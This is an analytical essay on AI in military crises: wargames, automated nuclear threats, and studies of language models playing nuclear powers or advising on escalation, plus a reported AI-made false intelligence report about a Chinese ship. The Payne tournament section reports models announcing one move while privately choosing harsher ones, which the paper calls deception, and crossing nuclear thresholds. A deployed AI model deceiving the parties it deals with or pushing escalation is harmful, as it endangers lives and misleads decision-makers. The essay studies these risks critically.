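2. Purple fires 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half get through and kill up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. Players choose a military response and decide which part of Purple's network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.
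3. Purple attacks Green as well, still with conventional weapons. It hits satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and ports that support submarines, and threatens to use nuclear weapons if Green strikes back. Players choose again.

In the last two rounds, players also rated how far their response might escalate the war, from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

| What CSIS compared | Group that knew | Group that didn't know | Statistically significant? |
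|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of response, round 1 | Mixed several kinds | Mixed several kinds | No |
| Average strength of response, round 1 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Part of the network to attack | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| Risk of nuclear escalation, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Conventional response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes | Yes |

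In round one, the two groups' average responses were similar, but they signalled differently. The group that didn't know about Purple's AI chose level 3 for 60 per cent of its responses (23), compared with 36 per cent (14) for the group that knew. The group that knew chose level 1 ten times, compared with four times for the other group. Its players expected Purple's AI to notice weak signals, such as a quiet diplomatic message or an extra surveillance flight. Players who didn't know about the AI used stronger signals to probe what Purple could do and how determined it was.

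By round three, both groups thought they were at war. The group that knew about Purple's AI tried to leave Purple a way out of the conflict, and discussed signalling to its algorithms as well as its leaders. The other group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hitting harder to make up for the intelligence they didn't have.

Players also worried about how Purple's software would classify their actions. In round one they wanted more surveillance of Purple, but thought its warning system might mistake this for preparation for an attack. The group that knew about the AI was somewhat reassured that wars are rare. If the software was trained on past events, its training data should contain many surveillance flights and few wars, so it should rate war as unlikely. This reasoning is plausible, but designers who fear missing a real attack may give the software criteria as broad as Patriot's.

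In round two, some players in the other group saw a danger in cutting Purple's communications. If Purple's algorithms stopped receiving new data, they might give its leaders worse advice. An attacker could therefore make a rival's AI less predictable when the attacker most needed to predict it.

### How much 29 players can show

With 14 or 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. If players' risk ratings had a standard deviation of one point, and not knowing about Purple's AI really raised the average rating by half a point, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The similar ratings of nuclear risk are therefore weak evidence that not knowing about the AI has no effect on those ratings.

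The findings that did show a difference are also weak. Those percentages for level 3 responses imply about 77 choices, but 29 players choosing three each should have made 87, so the tally seems to leave out about ten. If the 77 choices had been independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But each player made several choices, and the players discussed the crisis with one another, so one persuasive person could have influenced everyone in the room.

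If both sessions used both rooms, there were only four separate discussions. Even if the intelligence briefing had no effect, the two most aggressive rooms would both have had the vaguer briefing one time in six. CSIS also made at least six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and none of the effects were real, at least one would look significant at the 5 per cent level about a quarter of the time.

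The briefings may also have differed in more than one way. CSIS describes the AI in the first group's version as "known and balanced", so those players apparently knew that Purple's AI was about as good as their own, which is good news as well as information. A group told that Purple's AI was far better might have hit even harder, or given up on Orange. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and more versions of the briefing. A larger experiment is practical, since *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study of a fictional US-China crisis, recruited more than 100 national security experts.

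For now, the stronger strikes in round three are a reason to doubt Horowitz's suggestion that ignorance might make leaders careful. The group that didn't know about Purple's AI used more diplomacy at first, but turned to force after Purple's attacks made waiting seem dangerous. If real leaders behaved the same way, keeping an AI system secret might protect its owner from countermeasures early in a crisis but lead to heavier strikes on the owner later.

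### RAND's war between machines

CSIS's players made every decision themselves, but RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier game in which both sides could let machines decide. The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four countries had autonomous weapons.

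Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve. A captain who puts a ship's missile defences on automatic tells the enemy that nobody will hesitate if an attack comes. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the moves:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. It had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
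2. American and Japanese warships exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous. China watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
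6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued. Yuna Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. She recalls that it "was a different game" after the first human deaths.

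RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts widen a conflict by affecting the rival in ways nobody foresaw. The Sasakawa article emphasises two other explanations, which the moves above support at least as well. The Americans misread the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that sinking a ship with nobody on board was a minor step. Either could happen in a slow war. Speed may have mattered more within individual moves, such as the exchange of missiles at the end.

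The signal in step 2 is hard to assess for a similar reason. China did nothing after the warships switched to autonomous mode. The signal may have deterred it, but China may also not have noticed the switch, or may never have meant to attack.

RAND also drew a lesson from how each side combined people and machines. The United States and Japan mostly let people make decisions and put machines in danger, which gave people time to think and made losses easier to accept. China instead relied on machines for decisions, while its sailors were in the submarine that was sunk. China's combination was more dangerous, but it gave China the initiative, while its opponents spent most of the game reacting. A government that chose the safer combination might therefore come under pressure to abandon it.

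The weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour reflected what people assumed about future AI. The game also had no comparison group. It shows one way a crisis could get out of control, but not how likely that is.

### The flash-war argument

People who fear a "flash war" usually compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market recovered, but they argue that automated weapons could react to one another in the same way and that people would be unable to undo the result.

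A simple model shows the effect of speed. Suppose two border drones, A and B, exchange fire, and each responds with a fixed multiple of the force used against it. A's multiple is *a* and B's is *b*. Each pair of responses multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so the exchange grows if this product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

| A's multiple | B's multiple | Factor per exchange | Force after 20 exchanges |
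|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 8% of the original |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 7 times the original |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 45 times the original |

Nothing in the table depends on speed, so faster responses don't change whether the fighting grows, but they leave less time for anyone to stop it. If each response takes a second, 20 exchanges take 40 seconds. If each response takes a government a day, they take 40 days, which leaves time for somebody to telephone the other side. When the factor is below 1, fast systems also end the fighting sooner.

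Neither owner can calculate the factor alone. A can test its drones thoroughly and learn that *a* is 1.1, but the danger also depends on *b*. B might install an update that raises its multiple from 0.8 to 1.0, perhaps because its drones had been losing. Each side's drones could still pass their own tests, even though a stray shot would now start a battle that grows instead of shrinking.

A real exchange of fire can end even when the factor is above 1, because weapons run out of ammunition, lose contact with their targets, or have orders to stay inside an area. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, but no authority above two enemies could stop them both. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks". For the border drones, a firebreak could be a rule in fixed code that makes them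 stop after three shots until a person approves more. A drone that stops while its enemy continues may be destroyed, so each owner would want to know that the other's drones had the same rule.

### Would leaders keep people in charge?

CSIS thinks flash wars are unlikely because no senior leader would hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm. Harvard's Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan. In a blockade, it similarly expects American policymakers to limit autonomous systems to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see how advanced models reach their decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

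This is a good objection to the idea that software will start a major war by itself. No government has an obvious reason to give it that power, and leaders like to keep such decisions for themselves. The objection is less convincing for the small decisions that come before a major war. A president doesn't approve each shot a warship takes at an incoming missile, and a cyber or electronic defence that waits for a person may be too late. By the time leaders meet, their systems may already have sunk a ship, leaving them to manage a crisis they didn't choose.

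Having a person in charge can also make little difference, as the Patriot crew's shootdown of the Tornado showed. A leader might have more time to decide than that crew did, but would still depend on a picture of events that software had put together.

The CSIS experiment can't show whether people will keep control of military AI in a crisis. Its players had time to talk before each decision, and Purple's responses came from a script, so machines couldn't react to one another and nobody could lose control to them. A better test would give two teams real software, let it respond in seconds, and record how often players managed to stop an exchange they didn't want. The test would need repeating because, as Horowitz writes, the risks to stability may change as militaries gain experience with AI.

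### Threats that no person can call off

Giving up control, which has so far looked like a danger to avoid, could sometimes be useful to leaders. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other has to swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear states can use risk in a similar way, through a "threat that leaves something to chance".

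A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer doesn't factor in retaliation unless somebody programs it to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a computer would carry it out.

In one study, people in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. Others read that an AI system would launch the nuclear strike automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the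 system was switched on.

Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked, and how likely it was to use them by mistake if NATO didn't. They also said whether Britain should join an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment twice with members of the public and once with Members of Parliament. After the first survey, they softened the wording by removing the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would have the final say.

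| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for attacking | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| A nuclear accident seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

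In the first survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed an attack when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would decide. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported attacking despite the danger, so the automated threat failed to deter a large share of respondents.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because they became less willing to attack but did not think Russia was any more likely to respond with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The MPs also read both versions of the threat, in random order, while members of the public read only one. Seeing both may have led some MPs to treat the machine as the important difference, though earlier research suggests that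 this method generally works.

None of the survey participants had to decide anything, and most were not experts on nuclear weapons. The surveys also told them that the system was on, which a real government might never be able to confirm. A rival may not be able to see whether a launch program is running, so a leader could claim to have activated one without doing so. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim could make a threat more credible, but their surveys didn't test this.

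### Predictable weapons and bluffs

The same problem arises with conventional weapons. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a navy that blockades a coast with autonomous ships and warns that they will attack anything that comes too close. The outcome depends on whether the ships would behave as promised and whether the enemy understands the warning.

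| | The enemy gets the message | The enemy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The ships are predictable | A tripwire, which both sides understand | Only the defender knows what will happen |
| The ships are unpredictable | A bluff | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable case because the enemy knows exactly where the line is and the consequences of crossing it. A bluff works only until the enemy begins to doubt it, and that doubt may tempt the enemy to test the defender.

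Sacks's bluffing defender may be deceiving the enemy deliberately. But a navy that has overestimated its own ships, perhaps after good results in a simulator, would be bluffing without knowing it. The navy and the enemy would discover the mistake at the same time, when the ships let an intruder through or fired at something outside the line.

### The price of a believable threat

A machine that makes a threat believable can also carry it out by mistake. In the first British survey, the two effects were almost the same size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the threatening state, because the target may back down to avoid one. But this works only if backing down makes an accident less likely.

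The first row below shows invented figures for people's starting estimates. The second row adds the survey's 12 and 13 points to them.

| Who decides | Nuclear risk if NATO attacks | Nuclear risk if NATO holds back | Risk that NATO avoids by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| A computer | 52% | 28% | 24 points |

NATO gains no more safety by giving in to the automated threat, even though that threat looks more frightening. If the computer might launch whether or not NATO gives in, fear of the computer is no reason to obey Putin. Giving in would help more if Russia then switched the system off, so a state that automates its threat also has to persuade its rival that it would switch the system off in return.

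The risk of an accident depends heavily on what triggers the launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, that the United States needs its own dead-hand system.

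Few things other than a nuclear explosion would set off three kinds of sensor at once. The imaginary Russian system would react to missile launches and strike aircraft, which are much easier to confuse with something harmless. NATO aircraft take off every day, so even a very low error rate could soon produce a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and didn't pass the warning on, but a fully automated system would have no one to make that judgment.

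A leader weighing the benefit against the danger would need to know how rare such errors were. Suppose that automating a threat makes it 9 percentage points more likely to work (the figure for the MPs), and that an accidental nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as winning the dispute would be good. Automation would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.09 ÷ 1,000, or about 1 in 11,000, to the chance of an accident in each crisis. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for clean trials, it would take about 33,000 realistic crises without a mistake to show that the accident rate was that low. Testers could simulate that many, but they would have little real data on nuclear crises to check the simulator against. A leader who overrated the software might assume that the added risk was zero and switch it on.

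## Language models as crisis decision-makers and advisers

Unlike jammers or dogfighting programs, language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can write out reasons for their decisions in ordinary English, so their strategy might seem easier to judge. Armed forces already use them. The US military, for example, uses Claude in Maven. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model could influence such a decision through the assessments and options it gives to leaders.

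Two studies published in 2024 were among the first to test language models in simulated conflicts. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human experts the same simulated US-China crisis, which included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

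### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set up longer contests, in which models could build reputations and exploit them. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

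On every turn, each model produced four things:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, the rival's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and gave its confidence.
3. **Signal.** It publicly declared what it intended to do.
4. **Action.** It privately chose what to do, which didn't have to match the signal.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models couldn't see.

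| Payne's number | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from full surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion and nuclear threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mostly on military targets |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

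After each turn, the state that had taken the more escalatory action gained "territory" in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but in this game a state that made a concession would usually lose territory at once. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

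Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns.

| Model | Open-ended wins | Deadline wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most, crossing the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games (one in six, counting its game against itself twice) and in every deadline game. These figures may overstate how often it fired a weapon, because Payne counted any action numbered 450 or more, and a threat to destroy cities has a higher number than a strike on a military target.

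### Signals and actions

On average, the models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude managed 75 and 72 per cent, and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude's record depended on how far it escalated:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | Harsher than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
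| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and used it for deception later. That may be right, but the way he measured honesty could produce some of this pattern by itself. He counted a signal and action as matching if they were within 50 points. A model could announce sanctions (30), launch a full-scale assault (80), and still be counted as matching. Neighbouring nuclear options are usually 75 to 150 points apart, so being one step off usually counts as a mismatch. If the table uses the same rule, Claude would look less honest at high levels even if its honesty had stayed the same.

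The table also groups turns by what Claude did, but a rival has to predict Claude's action from what it announced. Suppose Claude announced a minor nuclear move 100 times, followed through 90 times, and threatened cities the other ten. All ten threats would be harsher than the signal, as in the table's bottom row, but a rival who believed every signal would still be right 90 per cent of the time. Over all its turns, Claude went further than its signals 18 per cent of the time and less far 10 per cent.

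The signals couldn't warn anyone in time, because each model saw its rival's signal only after committing to its own action. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger actions than it took. On turn 19 it announced and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional effort instead. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for bluffing, but this signal was accurate and arrived too late for Gemini to use.

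### A forecast that failed near the deadline

Claude was the best forecaster of the three models. Its predictions missed the rival's actual move by an average of 85 points, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude's worst mistakes came near deadlines.

One of them was in Standoff, a 12-turn scenario. By turn 11, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points and needed only about one more to win. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude wrote that this suggested its rival's resolve "may be cracking". It added that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back. It then forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), such as a test explosion.

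GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850). The forecast was wrong by 600 points, seven times Claude's average error, and GPT-5.2 won outright. The lead had swung by almost nine points within two turns at most. (In a real crisis, a threat wouldn't automatically win territory.)

Claude's forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record. But on every turn in that record, GPT-5.2 was certain to have several more chances to recover.

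A player with one fixed strategy can change its behaviour abruptly in this way. Suppose a losing player has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it escalates, but considers the danger of escalating as bad as a 30-point drop in that chance. The player then gains from escalating only if its chance of winning without escalating is below 30 per cent. That chance might be 50 per cent with six turns left, so the player holds back, but 5 per cent with one turn left, so it escalates. A rival who had watched only the early turns would conclude that the player was cautious.

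Nobody knows whether GPT-5.2 follows a rule like this. Its owner could still find out how it behaves near a deadline by simulating many deadlines, but a rival in a real crisis may have only a record of how it behaved in calmer moments.

### Other explanations for the deadline effect

If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's games were independent, a split as uneven as one in six against eight in eight would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So something about the deadline games probably changed its behaviour, but it may not have been the deadline.

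Payne built each deadline into a particular scenario, and some of those scenarios pushed models towards nuclear weapons in other ways. In the instructions for one, he told models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the other faced annihilation. In another, he warned of the destruction of the player's government and wrote that "all options must be considered". He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. Giving models the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

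Two results suggest that time mattered. GPT-5.2 also crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games about mining rights, where the stakes were economic. Claude made one of its largest jumps on turn 40, the last turn allowed in an open-ended game, when it announced that it would move tactical weapons forward but threatened cities instead. But these are only three games, and in all 21 games the scoring favoured whoever escalated further.

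An accident rule makes the most extreme results harder to interpret. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and it informed only the model whose action was replaced. Three times a model's action became full-scale nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Some of the paper's own footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing full-scale war, which shows how easily an observer can mistake an accident for a strategy.

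All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Reading the stated reasons

The three models wrote about 780,000 words during the tournament. Payne argues that these words show how the models made decisions, partly because of the order in which they wrote them. Each model wrote its reflection first, was shown it before making a forecast, and was shown both before choosing an action, so it couldn't simply choose an action and then invent a reflection to justify it.

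Writing a reason before a decision doesn't prove that the reason caused the decision. A researcher could test this by editing the reflection before the model reads it back. For example, the researcher could change Claude's note that its rival's resolve was weakening to say that the rival was about to attack. If Claude's choices stayed the same after many such edits, its notes would be a poor guide to its strategy.

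The tournament provides some evidence on each side. Claude described a limit short of full-scale nuclear war and never went past it. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often wrote that it was losing and that rivals were taking advantage of its restraint, but stayed restrained. Payne suspects this comes from training in which people reward a model for answers they consider helpful and harmless, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

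Some of the stated reasons also came from the instructions. Gemini wrote that it deliberately used its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, and Payne treats its talk of unpredictability as a sign of its strategic personality. But the quoted phrase appears in one of the two leader profiles that the models received before play, so Gemini may have been describing the role it was given. Payne replies that models given the same profiles behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the profiles didn't determine the models' actions, but weaker evidence that a model's description of its own character is true.

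Even an accurate reason can mislead a reader who misses a condition in it. At turn 7 of a Standoff game against Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral "when conventional responses remain available". Four turns later, in what appears to be the same game, it threatened Claude's cities. Someone who remembered only the restraint would have felt deceived, but the condition had left open what GPT-5.2 would do when conventional responses ran out.

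A rival would not normally see such notes. They could help the owner, who can compare thousands of them with what the model then did.

### Asking the same question five times

Payne's models faced a new situation on each turn, so his tournament doesn't show whether a model would make the same choice twice. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested this by giving eight models each prompt five times. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios for their benchmark, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence, such as one stating that the country's survival was at stake. These variations produced 9,514 prompts, and the models gave about 380,000 responses.

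In the escalation scenarios, models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would give 40 per cent. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

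That looks very different from Payne's results, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. The benchmark asks for a single recommendation, with no opponent and no score, while a model in Payne's game had many turns to cross the nuclear threshold and could win by doing so. A government that saw only one of these studies could badly misjudge how readily GPT-5.2 turns to nuclear weapons.

The five answers to a prompt often disagreed:

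| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear and others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Individual answers can be fairly predictable even when all five match on only 43 per cent of prompts. If the most likely answer to every prompt had the same probability *p*, all five answers would be that one in *p*⁵ of cases. Setting *p*⁵ = 0.43 gives *p* ≈ 0.84, so an observer who always predicted the most likely answer would be right about 84 per cent of the time. With *p* at 0.84, at least four answers would match on about 83 per cent of prompts, but they did so on only 67 per cent, so some prompts were much less predictable than this calculation assumes.

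A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. A model's record in one area also doesn't carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never recommended nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

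The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But an American analyst who tested a model by asking it to advise the United States would learn little about how it might advise North Korea.

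The study has no answers from human experts to compare with, so it can't show that the models are less consistent than people. Its multiple-choice format also leaves out options such as private talks. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

### How sampling settings contribute

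Language models often give different answers to the same question because their operators let them choose words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a score *z*. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*).

*T* is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the top-scoring word more likely, and near zero the software almost always picks it.

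Suppose, to keep things simple, that the model answers with a single word and has only three options.

| Temperature | Conventional threat | Nuclear threat | No escalation | All five answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 61% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a rival who knew the exact probabilities would still predict wrongly 30 per cent of the time. In Stratego, DeepNash also varies its moves at random, but it learned probabilities that make it hard to exploit. A language model's randomness comes from temperature, a general setting that nobody chose with an enemy in mind.

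Real answers contain many words, and a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and asked for a short rationale with each answer. They shuffled the options each time, so the 43 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from random sampling and how much from option order. Order probably had a modest effect on the escalation questions. Models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected if position didn't matter.

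An operator could set the temperature near zero to get steadier answers, but this wouldn't make the advice better. If a model would otherwise recommend a nuclear threat 51 per cent of the time and restraint 49 per cent, it will now recommend the threat every time, and a slight rewording of the question could reverse that. The leader wouldn't see how close the decision was. Running the model 100 times at the original temperature and telling the leader that 51 answers favoured the threat would be more informative.

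Even a model that rarely recommends a nuclear option is likely to do so at some point in a long crisis. If it recommends one in 8 per cent of its answers, a leader who consults it ten times has a 57 per cent chance of receiving that advice at least once, assuming the answers are independent. At 23 per cent, the chance is 93 per cent. A rival can't know which answers the leader saw, or whether the leader followed them.

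A rival also may not know the temperature setting, instructions or documents given to the model. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up for a particular job may behave differently from the basic versions they tested.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

An adviser can do harm without recommending anything. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that a document had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

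Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of what happened:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
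4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

Officials then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN relied on four unnamed sources, not all of whom vouched for every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passages in which CNN specifies which sources made which claims.

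| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of them |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN couldn't find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system | Unclear |

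The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so outsiders have no official confirmation of the story. The claim about war is also one person's judgement of what China would have done. Beijing might have only protested, although boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would still have been a serious provocation.

It isn't clear what made officials recheck the report. If a routine check caught the mistake, the system worked, though very late, but if somebody just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but in the CNN passage on Slashdot, the analyst wrote the report and officials found the error.

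The report's readers may not have known that a machine was involved, so their problem was different from automation bias. People can't adjust their trust in a chatbot's work if it looks like a colleague's. The second use of AI probably made this worse by putting a doubtful conclusion into a format that officers were used to trusting. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the same concern about nuclear forces, warning that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information.

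Tests of how readily a model escalates wouldn't have revealed this danger. A model that never recommends force can still misread a cargo manifest, and even cautious people may act on its mistake. To find such errors, testers would have to give the model manifests whose contents they already knew and count how often it reported weapons parts that weren't there.

Even rare errors could become frequent as more people use these tools. Hegseth's January strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to AI models, and US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. If 30,000 of those people each produced one AI-assisted assessment a week, and one in 10,000 assessments contained a false claim as serious as the one about the ship, there would be three such assessments a week. If checks caught 95 per cent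 of them, one would still get through about every seven weeks.

A label saying that an analyst used AI would help at first, but readers would probably stop noticing it once most reports carried one. Linking each important claim to its evidence would be more useful. An officer planning to board a ship could then check the manifest and ask an expert to identify the material.

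## AI and the search for hidden nuclear forces

A government that suspects a rival's AI has found its nuclear submarines has no direct way to check, because a navy that can track submarines keeps that ability secret. A wrong guess may be the most dangerous way to misjudge a rival's AI, since it could lead either side to fire first.

### Why nuclear forces hide

A nuclear attack is suicidal if the victim can still retaliate, so nuclear states spend heavily on second-strike capability. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said an attacker could remove that capability by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down whatever the victim launches. They consider all three very hard, even with AI. Cutting communications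 might not stop Britain from retaliating, because its submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a strike if an attack has destroyed the country.

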